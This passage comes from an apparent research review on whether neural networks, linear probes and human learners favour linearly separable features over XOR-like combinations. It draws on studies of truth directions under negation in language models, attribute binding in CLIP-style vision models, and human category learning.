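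The remainder was nearly zero at the input and grew through the layers. It reached between 9.6% and 24.5% of the variation among these averages, compared with 3.9% to 7.8% for the difference between nouns and verbs. The remainder covers 77 independent contrasts between words, while the noun–verb difference is a single contrast. Each of the 77 therefore accounts for only about 0.1% to 0.3% on average, far less than the noun–verb difference, so the remainder's larger total doesn't show that models encode combinations more strongly than the simple feature.

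Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class contributed independently to the next word, so the data contained nothing specific to any combination of the two. Networks with rectified units still developed a small combination-specific part. In the widest networks, this part typically made up about 0.6% of the structure and was statistically detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Linear networks cannot develop such a part. This is direct evidence that non-linear units can create XOR-like components as a by-product of learning something additive.

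### What a probe learns when one feature never varies

An accurate XOR probe shows only that a readout can find XOR when it is trained on XOR labels. Marks's argument about generalization is instead about which direction a readout uses when the labels fit both XOR and a simpler feature.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "pink" on objects that include no elephants. "Pink" and "pink or an elephant but not both" have the same labels on these objects, but opposite labels on elephants. If the layer has a separate direction for each concept, the probe will use both, because a readout with small weights spreads them over every direction that fits the training labels.

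Let the activity along the "pink" direction be +1 or −1, and let the activity along the XOR direction be +r or −r. The probe with the smallest weights that scores +1 for pink objects and −1 for others puts a weight of 1/(1 + r²) on the "pink" direction and r/(1 + r²) on the XOR direction. For a pink elephant, the XOR direction reverses, and the score becomes

(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

| Strength of XOR relative to "pink" (r) | Score for a pink elephant | Probe's answer |
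|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | "pink" |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | "pink" |
| 1 | 0 | undecided |
| 2 | −0.60 | "not pink" |

Marks considered the case r = 1, in which the probe would do no better than chance on elephants. Probes usually generalize better than that, so XOR directions are either absent or weaker than the directions for simple features. Marks's data suggested that they are weaker. The activity varied most along a direction that tracked "not", and "Alice" appeared along the third strongest direction. Their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onward.

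Shah replied that a weaker XOR direction need not cause errors, since the probe's answer stays correct as long as r is below 1. The table supports this, although noise would cause more errors as the score approaches zero. The effect of strength also explains how a readout can come to use an XOR direction. The normalization step in the unsupervised method that started the debate removes one of the simple directions. Shah expected that without this step the method would nearly always find the simple feature.

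XOR directions are therefore evidence that a linear readout of a trained network can represent XOR, but the readout may still be biased against it. Any such bias comes from the relative strength of the two directions, as it did in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained to output both an easy and a hard feature.

### Negation, an XOR that models need

Shah thought that models might compute some XORs because they are useful, and negation is the clearest example. A sentence like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true if either the city and country match or the sentence contains "not", but not both, so its truth is the XOR of "match" and "not". A model that often needs to combine other features with "not" might compute such XORs routinely, which would help explain "Alice" XOR "not". The XOR of "true" and "banana" is harder to explain this way because it has no obvious use.

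A training set of affirmative statements is like the one in the worked example. None of the statements contains "not", so "match" and "true" have the same labels, and a probe trained only on them could use either direction. On negated statements, the two labels always differ. If "match" is the stronger direction, the probe should label true negated statements false and false ones true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, observed this reversal in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe at every layer on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked nearly all false negated statements above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

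They also measured how much of the variance related to truth lay along two directions. One gives the right answer for affirmative statements and the wrong one for negated statements, so it tracks "match". The other tracks truth whether or not the statement contains "not". At layer 7, the "match" direction explained about 38% of this variance and the truth direction about 10%. At layer 12 they were roughly equal, at 33% each, and in later layers the truth direction explained more. The formula above predicts that probes trained on affirmative statements will stop failing around the layer where the two are equal, which agrees well with the results.

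Poulis and colleagues use these results to reinterpret a 2024 report by Bürger and colleagues that language models represent truth in a two-dimensional space. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the model was partway between the two encodings.

The later layers matter most for the hypothesis, because there the XOR is stronger than the simple feature from which the model computes it. XOR-like features are therefore not always weak. Two facts support treating "match" as the simpler feature, even though it is also the XOR of "true" and "not". Its direction becomes dominant before that of "true", and the model has to look up the country to compute either feature but needs an extra step only for "true".

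A smaller model shows a similar conflict. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts written in four forms, true or false and with or without negation. The score is the probability that a direction ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Direction | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| From affirmative statements only | 0.981 | 0.079 |
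| From both kinds, combined | not reported | 0.954 |

Truth was readable in this layer, but "match" was the stronger feature. The difference between true and false affirmative statements had a cosine of −0.415 with the corresponding difference for negated ones. A cosine of 1 would mean that the differences reflected only truth, and −1 that they reflected only "match". If the two differences are equally large, "match" accounts for about 71% of their squared size and truth for 29%. Vicidomini also looked for the strongest direction among true–false pairs, without using information about which pairs contained "not", and found one almost the same as the "match" direction (cosine 0.959).

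These findings also fit Marks's transfer tests. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice" worked on ones beginning with "Bob", but probes transferred much less well from affirmative to negated statements. Only the XOR involving negation was strong enough to disrupt a probe. The model needs to combine "match" with "not" to determine truth, whereas the speaker's name makes no difference to whether Paris is in France.

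More complicated combinations of facts become readable in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" was almost perfectly readable by the early to middle layers, much like that of a single fact. Statements such as "exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany" became readable only in later layers. The conjunction is linearly separable over the individual facts, but the "exactly 2" rule is not, because its answer changes from "no" to "yes" and back as the count rises. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but the counting task also involves more facts and a longer sentence.

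Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested more widely whether truth directions hold up under logical transformations. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study found that they generalized strongly across simple transformations but less well to more complex question-answering datasets. Negation may thus involve one particular XOR that training rewards so often that the model learns it thoroughly.

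### The same question in animal brains

Neuroscientists had found a similar kind of code in monkeys. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of task variables. The mixing helps a linear readout with XOR only if it is non-linear, meaning that a neuron's response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that such neurons add dimensions to the population's activity, which lets a linear readout make more groupings. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) notes that brain areas almost always mix features non-linearly to some degree, and argues that this may help unreliable neurons transmit information reliably. If so, a brain would benefit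 from encoding combinations even when no task requires their XOR.

Bernardi and colleagues (2020) studied how such codes can also support generalization. The measure used in this work resembles Marks's example. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes training a linear decoder to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then testing it on blue ones. The decoder succeeds when the activity encodes shape and colour along separate directions. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* applied this kind of test to XOR, in a task where an XOR of two variables determined the reward. Early in learning, the monkeys' prefrontal neurons encoded all the available variables in many dimensions. As the animals learned, the activity became lower-dimensional, and XOR decoders generalized much better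 across conditions. Signals about the expected reward or the coming movement could have produced the same effect, so the researchers ran a second experiment to separate these from an abstract code for XOR.

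## New combinations of known attributes in vision models

Researchers can test an image model on "pink elephant" in two ways. They can show a single pink elephant to a model that has seen pink things and elephants but never a pink elephant, and ask for the object's colour and kind. Or they can show a scene with several objects and ask which colour belongs to which object. A model that uses the code best suited to the first test cannot pass the second.

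An image model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of activities that later readouts use. Suppose the embedding of a single object is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its kind. Then

pink elephant = pink ball + grey elephant − grey ball

The scores of a linear readout obey the same equation. This additive rule led kernel models to OR instead of XOR, but here it lets a readout for "pink" trained on the other three objects give the right answer for the unseen pink elephant.

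### Varied combinations and additive codes

Whether an image model learns such a code depends on its training data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name two attributes of each picture, such as a digit's identity and colour. Each attribute had its own linear readout and n values. During training, each value appeared with only k of the other attribute's n values.

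When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, the networks were almost always right on familiar combinations. On new ones, accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78%, though in every dataset accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%. A likely reason for the drops is that when each colour occurs with only two of three digits, the colour partly predicts the digit, which gives the networks a shortcut.

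Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not solve the problem. With one combination per value, accuracy on new combinations stayed 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones, even with four times as many pictures. But in that design each colour always goes with the same shape, so more pictures could not show whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. Adding more values or combinations did help. Most pairings of common adjectives and nouns never occur in the captions of LAION-400M, a widely used training set, so large collections of web images may lack this variety.

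As the training data included a larger share of the attribute combinations, the networks went through three stages. The table's third column gives R², the share of the variance in the embeddings explained by a sum of one vector per attribute.

| Combinations seen in training | Probe accuracy when trained on all combinations | Fit of the additive code | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
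| Under 10% | below 80% | poor | near chance |
| About 25–75% | about 100% | improving | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | about 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle stage, a linear readout can decode the attributes from the embeddings, but one trained on some combinations still fails on others. Additive structure appears later, along with reliable transfer to new combinations.

Uselis and colleagues also proved that if the code is exactly additive and the attribute vectors are as independent as possible, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalization. From one combination, the learner gets only a total, such as pink plus ball. With a second, it can compare totals and build new combinations by adding and subtracting familiar ones, provided the familiar combinations link all the values together.

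They applied this method to two large pretrained models. CLIP learns to give matching images and captions similar embeddings, and DINOv2 learns from images alone. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on some attributes. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes. Neither was perfect, so their codes are only partly additive.

### When transfer requires an additive code

An additive code is sufficient for this kind of transfer. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that it is also necessary under stricter requirements. They assumed a fixed encoder, two-valued attributes, and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. They required that every permitted training set produce a readout that classifies all combinations correctly, and that all these readouts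 assign the same probabilities to every image.

For k attributes, the theorem applies when the training set consists of either any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 of the 2ᵏ combinations, or one combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in a single attribute. With colour and kind, both are any three of the four combinations, as in the hidden pink elephant example. Under these conditions, every embedding must be a sum of one vector per attribute, and the change from grey to pink must be at right angles to the change from ball to elephant.

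The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on this loss finds the boundary with the largest margin. Because the probabilities must also be identical, every training example lies exactly on the margin. Changing a ball into an elephant therefore leaves the score for "pink" unchanged. Changing the colour shifts the embedding by a fixed vector, and the readout's weights for "pink" point along that vector. Since changing the object does not affect this score, it must shift the embedding at right angles to the colour change.

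Suppose the code is additive, and the changes for colour and object are equally large but have a cosine of 0.3. Suppose also that each readout is scaled so that the training examples nearest its boundary score +1 and −1. If the training set omits the pink elephant, the readout for "pink" gives it a score of +1. If the training set omits the pink ball instead, the readout gives the ball only 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The two readouts assign the same labels but different probabilities, which match only when the cosine is zero.

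Right angles are therefore necessary largely because the theory requires identical probabilities, which Uselis and colleagues regard as an idealization. In this example, correct labels require only a cosine below 0.5. Uselis and colleagues also point out that in their theory the readout is retrained on many training sets, whereas in practice developers train an encoder once, on one dataset.

CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) showed part of the predicted structure. A sum of attribute vectors explained about 40% to 60% of the variance in the directions that probes use, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between changes in different attributes was 0.09 to 0.12 in these models and 0.32 in an untrained encoder. In the calculation above, a cosine of 0.1 would lower the new pink ball's score only to 0.8.

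Models with more additive embeddings also did better on new combinations when the researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations. This is a correlation across models, and better training may have improved both additivity and performance. The theory also sets a minimum of only k dimensions for representing k attributes, however many values each attribute has. But it treats each image as a list of attributes, and Uselis and colleagues note that such a list leaves out which attribute belongs to which object.

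### Two objects in one scene

Suppose the embedding of a whole scene is the sum of the vectors for all the attributes in it. A scene with a pink ball and a grey elephant then has the same embedding as one with a grey ball and a pink elephant:

(pink + ball) + (grey + elephant) = (grey + ball) + (pink + elephant)

No readout, linear or non-linear, can tell the two scenes apart. This is a more serious failure than the one with XOR, where the four kinds of object have different codes and a non-linear readout can sort them. The equation is the same as in the proof about XOR, where these two pairs of objects had equal total scores, except that here the totals are the embeddings.

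A linear readout that correctly picks out a pink elephant shown alone gives false alarms in scenes with a grey elephant and a pink ball, because "pink" and "elephant" together pass its threshold.

When a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' codes, it distinguishes these two scenes only if those codes contain an XOR-like part, such as the product of an object's two attributes, each coded as +1 or −1. The pink ball and the grey elephant then contribute −1 each, for a total of −2, while the grey ball and the pink elephant contribute +1 each, for a total of +2. The XOR direction therefore records which attributes go together in a two-object scene, even though it seems useless for describing a single object.

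Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no model of CLIP's kind can avoid the problem. In their analysis, the embedding of a two-object image should be as similar as possible to both objects and as dissimilar as possible to all others. If the vectors for all objects roughly cancel out, the best embedding is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length 1. They also assume that an attribute such as "red" shifts the embeddings of a car and a ball in the same direction and by the same amount, apart from random noise. It follows that swapping the two objects' attributes leaves the embedding of the scene unchanged.

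The second assumption rules out any part of the code that depends systematically on the pairing. Whether trained models have such a part has to be tested.

### What CLIP stores and what it uses

When matching images to captions, CLIP behaves as if each scene were an unordered list of attributes. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) showed it images of two objects, each with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP gave the correct caption the higher similarity score about half the time. Yet linear probes trained on either the image embeddings or the caption embeddings alone usually predicted the attribute of a particular object correctly.

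| Dataset | Right caption chosen | Right caption chosen after a linear map | Probe on image | Probe on caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured solids) | 58% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 50% | 94% | 95% | 100% |

In PUG:SPAR, an object's attributes depend on whether it is on the left or right, which gives a probe a shortcut. PUG:SPARE was built to remove this shortcut, and the probes still did well.

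The paper compares the probes with a random baseline of 12%, for eight attributes. A better comparison is about 50%, because a code that merely lists the two colours in a scene lets a probe guess between them. Encoders trained to recognize attributes without pairing them scored 66% on images and 85% on captions. CLIP scored well above them on both, although the gap is smaller for captions.

In another test, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 distractors, while matching images against captions stayed at chance. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as further evidence of binding, which means recording which attributes belong to the same object. However, a linear classifier could also pass this test using an additive code, which records no pairings. The number of red things equals the number of cubes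 when the red sphere is absent and exceeds it by one when the sphere is present, and a weighted sum can detect that difference. The swapped scenes are therefore stronger evidence of binding.

CLIP fails to use what it stores because of how it compares an image with a caption. It multiplies their embeddings unit by unit and sums the products. If two captions differ only along a product direction, their scores differ only when the image embedding has a component along that direction. Images and captions can each have a direction for the pairing, but if the two directions are at right angles, the scores tie.

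The linear map in the table tests this explanation. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the caption embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers. On CLEVR, the cosine between the weights of the image and caption probes rose from 0.20 to 0.75, and matching became nearly perfect, though the map slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects. This success contradicts the view of Kang and colleagues that transforming CLIP's embeddings cannot help. Their method keeps the similarities between every word and every image patch and trains a small network to score them. On one test of colours, it raised accuracy from 63% to 96%.

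#### A part for each combination

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) later examined how CLIP stores the pairings. A sum of attribute vectors explained up to 71% of the variance among its embeddings of two-object images, and a sum of whole-object vectors explained up to 84%. For captions, the figures were 84% and 92%. These estimates let the vectors vary with an object's position in the scene.

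The smaller, combination-specific part encodes which attributes belong to the same object. When the researchers subtracted the attribute vectors from image embeddings and trained new probes, accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for attributes, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects. Subtracting the whole-object vectors reduced both accuracies to almost zero. Subtracting one object's vector from a scene's embedding and adding another's also gives an embedding very close to that of the scene with the objects swapped.

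CLIP does not seem to construct these combination-specific parts by a general rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of each object's attributes, then tested them on objects with new combinations of attributes. Once training covered more than 30% of the objects, the predicted embeddings matched the right attributes with over 80% accuracy, but for image embeddings, accuracy on whole objects never exceeded 20%. CLIP may therefore store something particular to each combination, like an entry in a lookup table. If two encoders fill in such tables separately, there is little reason to expect their entries for a new combination to match. The linear map's success is compatible with this account, because its tests concerned binding in general, not whether binding extends to new combinations.

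#### Crowded scenes

Linear readouts recover less when scenes contain more objects. The accuracy of probes on CLIP's image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes, while probes on captions stayed above 80%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested DINOv2 on scenes of 18 objects, each with one of 8 colours and one of 8 shapes. They measured how many bits of information an embedding carries about which of the 64 possible colour-shape combinations are present. Full information would be 39.9 bits. They also calculated how much of this information goes beyond which colours and shapes are present, to isolate the binding, or which colours go with which shapes.

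| Input to the probe | Type of probe | Share of all information about objects | Share beyond colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the image | linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary of the image | quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary of the image | deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All image patches | attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe recovered almost no binding information from the summary, although a probe that could multiply activities together recovered a good deal. This is some of the clearest evidence that a linear readout can miss combinations that a network encodes. Some binding information is probably missing from the summary altogether, since even the deep network recovered less than half of what the patches contain. In a related test with seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP's embeddings contained 48% of the binding information at ordinary image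 resolution and 56% at a higher one.

These results are consistent with the nearly perfect probes for two objects, because they come from different models and scenes with different numbers of objects. In simple scenes, CLIP retains binding information in a form that linear readouts can use but caption matching does not. In crowded scenes, image summaries lose much of this binding information.

### Codes that bind attributes to objects

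*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys proposals for codes that preserve such structure. One simple proposal gives each object a slot. If x and y are the codes of two objects, the scene's code is Ax + By, where A and B are different fixed matrices. Swapping the colours now changes the code, because "pink" has a different direction in each slot.

A linear readout still cannot use this code to detect a pink elephant that may be in either slot. A pink elephant and a grey ball can be arranged in two ways, as can a grey elephant and a pink ball. Each pair of arrangements contains every colour and every kind of object once in each slot, so a linear readout gives both pairs the same total score. It therefore cannot score both pink-elephant arrangements above both of the others. A quadratic readout can, by multiplying "pink" and "elephant" within each slot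 and adding the results. A code of this sort could explain why a quadratic probe read so much more from DINOv2 than a linear probe did.

Another proposal is to multiply every component of an object's colour vector by every component of its shape vector, then sum each product over all objects. With one unit per colour and one per shape, this amounts to the local code in Thorpe's scheme. The table compares the options for scenes of two objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes.

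| Code for a scene | Directions needed | Distinguishes swapped scenes | Linear readout finds "pink" | Linear readout finds "pink elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of attributes | 16 | no | yes | no |
| Two slots | 32 | yes | yes | no |
| All products | 64 | yes | yes | yes |

The last code makes every combination readable but, like any local code, does not transfer automatically, so a readout trained on pink balls learns no weight for pink elephants. The sum of attributes transfers automatically but does not make every combination readable. Slots have a less severe transfer problem, because a readout that learns "pink" in one slot has not learned it in the other.

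Several schemes compress the products into fewer dimensions. One scheme, for binary codes, rearranges the digits of y and combines them with x by XOR, digit by digit. Applying XOR to the result and the rearranged y recovers x. Wattenberg and Viégas report that a 2022 search of CLIP found little sign of product-based codes.

A model can also attach a shared tag to the attributes of one object, so that a later layer can match the tags. Researchers have found evidence of such tags in language models. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports that models that answer questions about images use an object's location as a tag that does not depend on the object's content, and it traces binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

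Some networks learn embeddings that combine sums and products of attribute vectors. Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-style pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects. With enough varied training, the models could identify objects with combinations of attributes they had never seen. With 400 possible objects, this required training on about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%. A sum of attribute vectors could reproduce this ability only when a product of attribute vectors was added. Across about 500 models, the ones that generalized best were also the ones whose embeddings this formula fitted best. The same formula recovered almost no binding from CLIP or DINOv2. A summary embedding can therefore support both tests, with a simple similarity score as the readout,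 if training leads the earlier layers to compute products by a general rule.

Models can also avoid the problem by processing one object at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The similarities among its codes for single objects correlated more strongly with an additive pattern (0.93) than with a pattern that has a separate code for each combination of attributes (0.63). When the model searched for a target such as a green T, its attention went mostly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape.

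The researchers then fine-tuned one version to answer directly and another to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Both learned to detect a single target among 50 objects. Only the version that listed objects stayed accurate when there were more targets, even though extra targets should have made the task easier. In a counting task, both versions trained on small numbers of objects. On images with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy dropped to 0% on the larger counts, while the listing version still counted well. Listing objects turns a crowded scene into a series of single-object tests, which suit an additive code well.

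## Concept learning in people and in language models

In the early 1960s, psychologists began comparing how people learn XOR and linearly separable concepts. If learners in general prefer separable concepts, people should too. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used eight objects that differed in three yes-or-no features, such as colour, shape and size. People saw one object at a time, guessed which of two categories it belonged to and then learned the answer. Each category contained four objects, and there are only six ways to divide the objects like this if it doesn't matter which feature is which. The table lists them in the notation of *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024), where each digit is the value of one feature.

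| Type | Objects in category A | Rule for category A |
|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | the first feature is 0 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | the first two features match |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | the third feature determines whether the first or the second has to be 0 |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | at least two features are 0 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | the first feature is 0, with one exception in each category |
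| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | an even number of features are 1 |

Type II is an XOR of two features, because "match" is the complement of XOR and the category names are interchangeable. Type VI is the parity of all three features. Only Types I and IV are linearly separable. In Type III, for example, one category contains 010 and 101, and the other contains 011 and 100. Each pair includes both values of every feature once, so a linear readout gives the two pairs the same total score and cannot separate the categories.

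A learner that relied on single features should therefore find Type IV easy and Type II about as hard as parity, but people showed neither pattern. The last column of the next table gives error rates from a 1994 replication by Nosofsky and colleagues, as reproduced in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025).

| Type | Variance that single features explain | Features in the shortest formula, counting repeats | Errors by people |
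|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100% | 1 | 2.0% |
| II (XOR) | 0% | 4 | 5.7% |
| III | 50% | 4 | 10.2% |
| IV (separable) | 75% | 5 | 11.2% |
| V | 25% | 6 | 12.1% |
| VI (parity) | 0% | 10 | 20.5% |

People made about half as many errors on XOR (Type II) as on the linearly separable Type IV, possibly because Type II involves only two features, so people can ignore the third.

Later work has weakened this result. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, describe Types II to V as roughly equal in difficulty, with Type I easier and Type VI harder. Kurtz and colleagues (2013) found in a series of experiments that Type II was easier than Type IV under some conditions but equally hard or harder under others. They also found signs that putting rules into words plays a part. It is therefore safer to conclude that separability gives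 people no consistent advantage than that they find XOR easy.

### Formula length

In 2000, Jacob Feldman showed that the difficulty of a concept for people closely follows the length of its shortest logical formula. In the table, this length is the number of times features appear in a formula built from AND, OR and NOT. "The first two features match" has length four, because it means "both are 1, or both are 0". "At least two of three" has length five and can be written as "x and (y or z), or y and z". This measure resembles K_DNF but allows any nesting, which reduces the length for the parity of three features from 12 to 10.

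Formula length, like K_DNF, increases from a single feature to AND to XOR, so for two-feature concepts, a learner that prefers short formulas would behave as both forms of the hypothesis predict. But separability can't be the reason for this order, because XOR has a shorter formula than Type IV, which is separable.

The measure also depends on which operations count as basic. If XOR were one of them, a formula for the parity of three features would use each feature once, making parity simpler than Type IV. People find parity the hardest of the six types, which suggests they do not treat XOR as a basic operation, at least in this task.

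### Concepts with four features

Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) compared a linearly separable concept with a non-separable one. Marinescu and colleagues list the objects in the non-separable concept as 0011, 1100 and 0000 in one category and 1111, 1010 and 0101 in the other. The pair 0011 and 1100 contains each feature once, as does the pair 1010 and 0101, so no linear boundary can separate the categories. People found this concept easier than the separable one.

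The second category does have a short rule: an object belongs to it if it has the first and third features, or the second and fourth. This rule has the same form as "a pink elephant or a striped tiger". Each category had only three objects, so people may have memorized them instead of finding the rule, but either way separability didn't help.

Medin, Altom and colleagues designed another concept in 1982 that works much like the competition experiments on networks. People learned to categorise eight objects, each with four features. The first two features each agreed with the category on six of the eight objects. The last two were useless individually, but people could predict the category perfectly from whether the two matched. So a learner could use either two unreliable single features or one reliable XOR.

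Four of the new test objects separate these strategies, because both single features point to one category and the XOR points to the other. In data from 1993 that Marinescu and colleagues reproduce, people's answers agreed with the XOR about 39% of the time after one block of training and about 65% by the end. People thus started with the simple features and then partly moved to the XOR, unlike the networks that kept relying on a linear feature when a more complex one was more reliable.

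People also learn roughly linear rules first, as networks do. In a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda, 32 people learned to sort 14 nonsense words into two categories. Most of the words resembled their own category's typical word, but one in each category looked more like the other category's. Early in training, the model that best described people's answers was a prototype model, which compares each word with the typical member of each category. When each feature is either on or off, this amounts to thresholding a weighted sum. Later, an exemplar model, which compares each word with all the known members of both categories, fitted better. Nakkiran and colleagues' networks learned to classify images in a similar order.

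With enough practice, people can learn categories much more complex than XOR. In *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, Bennett and Gobet (2025) describe a study in which five people learned to sort circles into categories with highly non-linear boundaries. They also warn that results from simple artificial categories may not carry over to natural ones. For example, exemplar models usually outperform other models on complex artificial categories, but they did not in a study of 10,000 natural images.

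People may show the weak form of the hypothesis more clearly than networks do. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) considers a learner that has seen a green diamond called "dax" and a purple diamond and a purple circle both called "fep", and must now name a green circle. As with the hidden pink elephant, the learner has not seen this combination, so "green" and "green but not a circle" both fit the data. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, people typically go by colour and answer "dax". A learner that relies on overall similarity is undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with one category and its shape with the other. Standard networks behaved more like the similarity-based learner.

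### Networks trained on many concepts

Jagadish and colleagues trained transformers to learn a new category from a sequence of labelled examples without further changes to their weights. The transformers shared a design that ended in a linear readout, but each trained on a different collection of about 10,000 tasks. In one collection, every category had a linear boundary. In another, small networks with random weights produced the labels. In the third, the language model Claude 2 generated realistic problems, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. The researchers then tested the transformers on Shepard's six types.

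| Type | Errors after training on linear tasks | Errors after training on random networks | Errors after training on realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6.9% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| II (XOR) | 40.9% | 34.1% | 8.9% |
| III | 24.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| IV (separable) | 14.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| V | 28.8% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| VI (parity) | 42.0% | 39.8% | 11.7% |

In the first two columns, XOR is nearly as hard as parity, and the order of difficulty exactly follows the share of variance that single features explain. The random networks probably had this effect because they were tanh networks whose small weights made them nearly linear.

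Training on realistic tasks removed almost all of XOR's disadvantage. The readout was linear in every case, so the difference must come from what the layers below it learned. This is some of the most direct evidence that experience can override a bias toward separable concepts. It also means a network can acquire such a bias from its training tasks.

The comparison has limits. The researchers adjusted how randomly the models answered to match people's results as closely as possible, which affects the size of the models' errors. They also report that the transformer trained on realistic tasks reproduced the human order of difficulty, but in their figures XOR is slightly harder than Types III to V. Most of the realistic tasks were close to linear, and the experiment doesn't show which of their properties made XOR easier.

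#### A prior for short formulas

Marinescu and colleagues deliberately gave networks a preference for short formulas. They drew 10,000 concepts from Rational Rules, a 2008 model by Goodman and colleagues in which people weigh possible formulas and favour short ones. They used these concepts to train a network's starting weights so that it could learn a new concept in a few steps of gradient descent. Unlike the transformers above, this network still learns each concept by changing its weights.

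The network's order of difficulty on Shepard's types broadly matched people's, and it also learned Medin and Schwanenflugel's non-separable concept more easily than the separable one. A bias built into the starting weights can therefore change which concepts gradient descent learns easily.

When 12% or 27% of the labels in the network's earlier training were wrong, XOR (Type II) became harder than Type III. This is probably because a network trained on so many wrong labels learns a rule that is only roughly right. The rule "the first feature is 0" is correct for six of the eight objects in Type III, but any rule based on a single feature is correct for only four in Type II.

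The prior also failed on the 1982 concept. The network classified at least 96% of the training objects correctly, but on the four new objects that distinguish the strategies, its answers matched the XOR only about 25% of the time, compared with about 65% for people. It had apparently memorized the training objects while generalizing from the single features. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the network was trained on too few concepts of this kind, because the prior makes long formulas rare.

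A standard network without this earlier training, when trained on nine objects from another classic experiment, gave every object the same 52% chance of belonging to category A. It had not learned to tell the objects apart, so its answers don't show whether networks are biased for or against separable concepts. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) found that networks with enough training to learn Boolean concepts from scratch also learn those with shorter formulas more easily.

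Lake and colleagues trained a transformer on a million sets of examples from Rational Rules and then fine-tuned it on people's answers. The answers came from 48 adults aged 18 to 21 and 48 aged 60 to 87, who learned Types I to IV. The fine-tuned network predicted new participants' answers better than Rational Rules did, and better than a network trained only on the answers. Fine-tuning also raised the share of cases that a single-feature rule described best at the end of the first block, from 2% to 17% for younger adults and from 2% to 5% for older ones. People thus seem to favour single features early in learning even more than a preference for short formulas would predict.

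### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a concept from labelled examples in its prompt. Its weights stay fixed while it reads them, so any preference it shows comes from earlier training on text. If the model infers an XOR this way, it can represent XOR and recognize it from examples. Gradient descent might still select a different concept if the model were fine-tuned on the same examples. In the fine-tuning experiments that compared pairs of features, for instance, a language model usually followed the stronger single feature.

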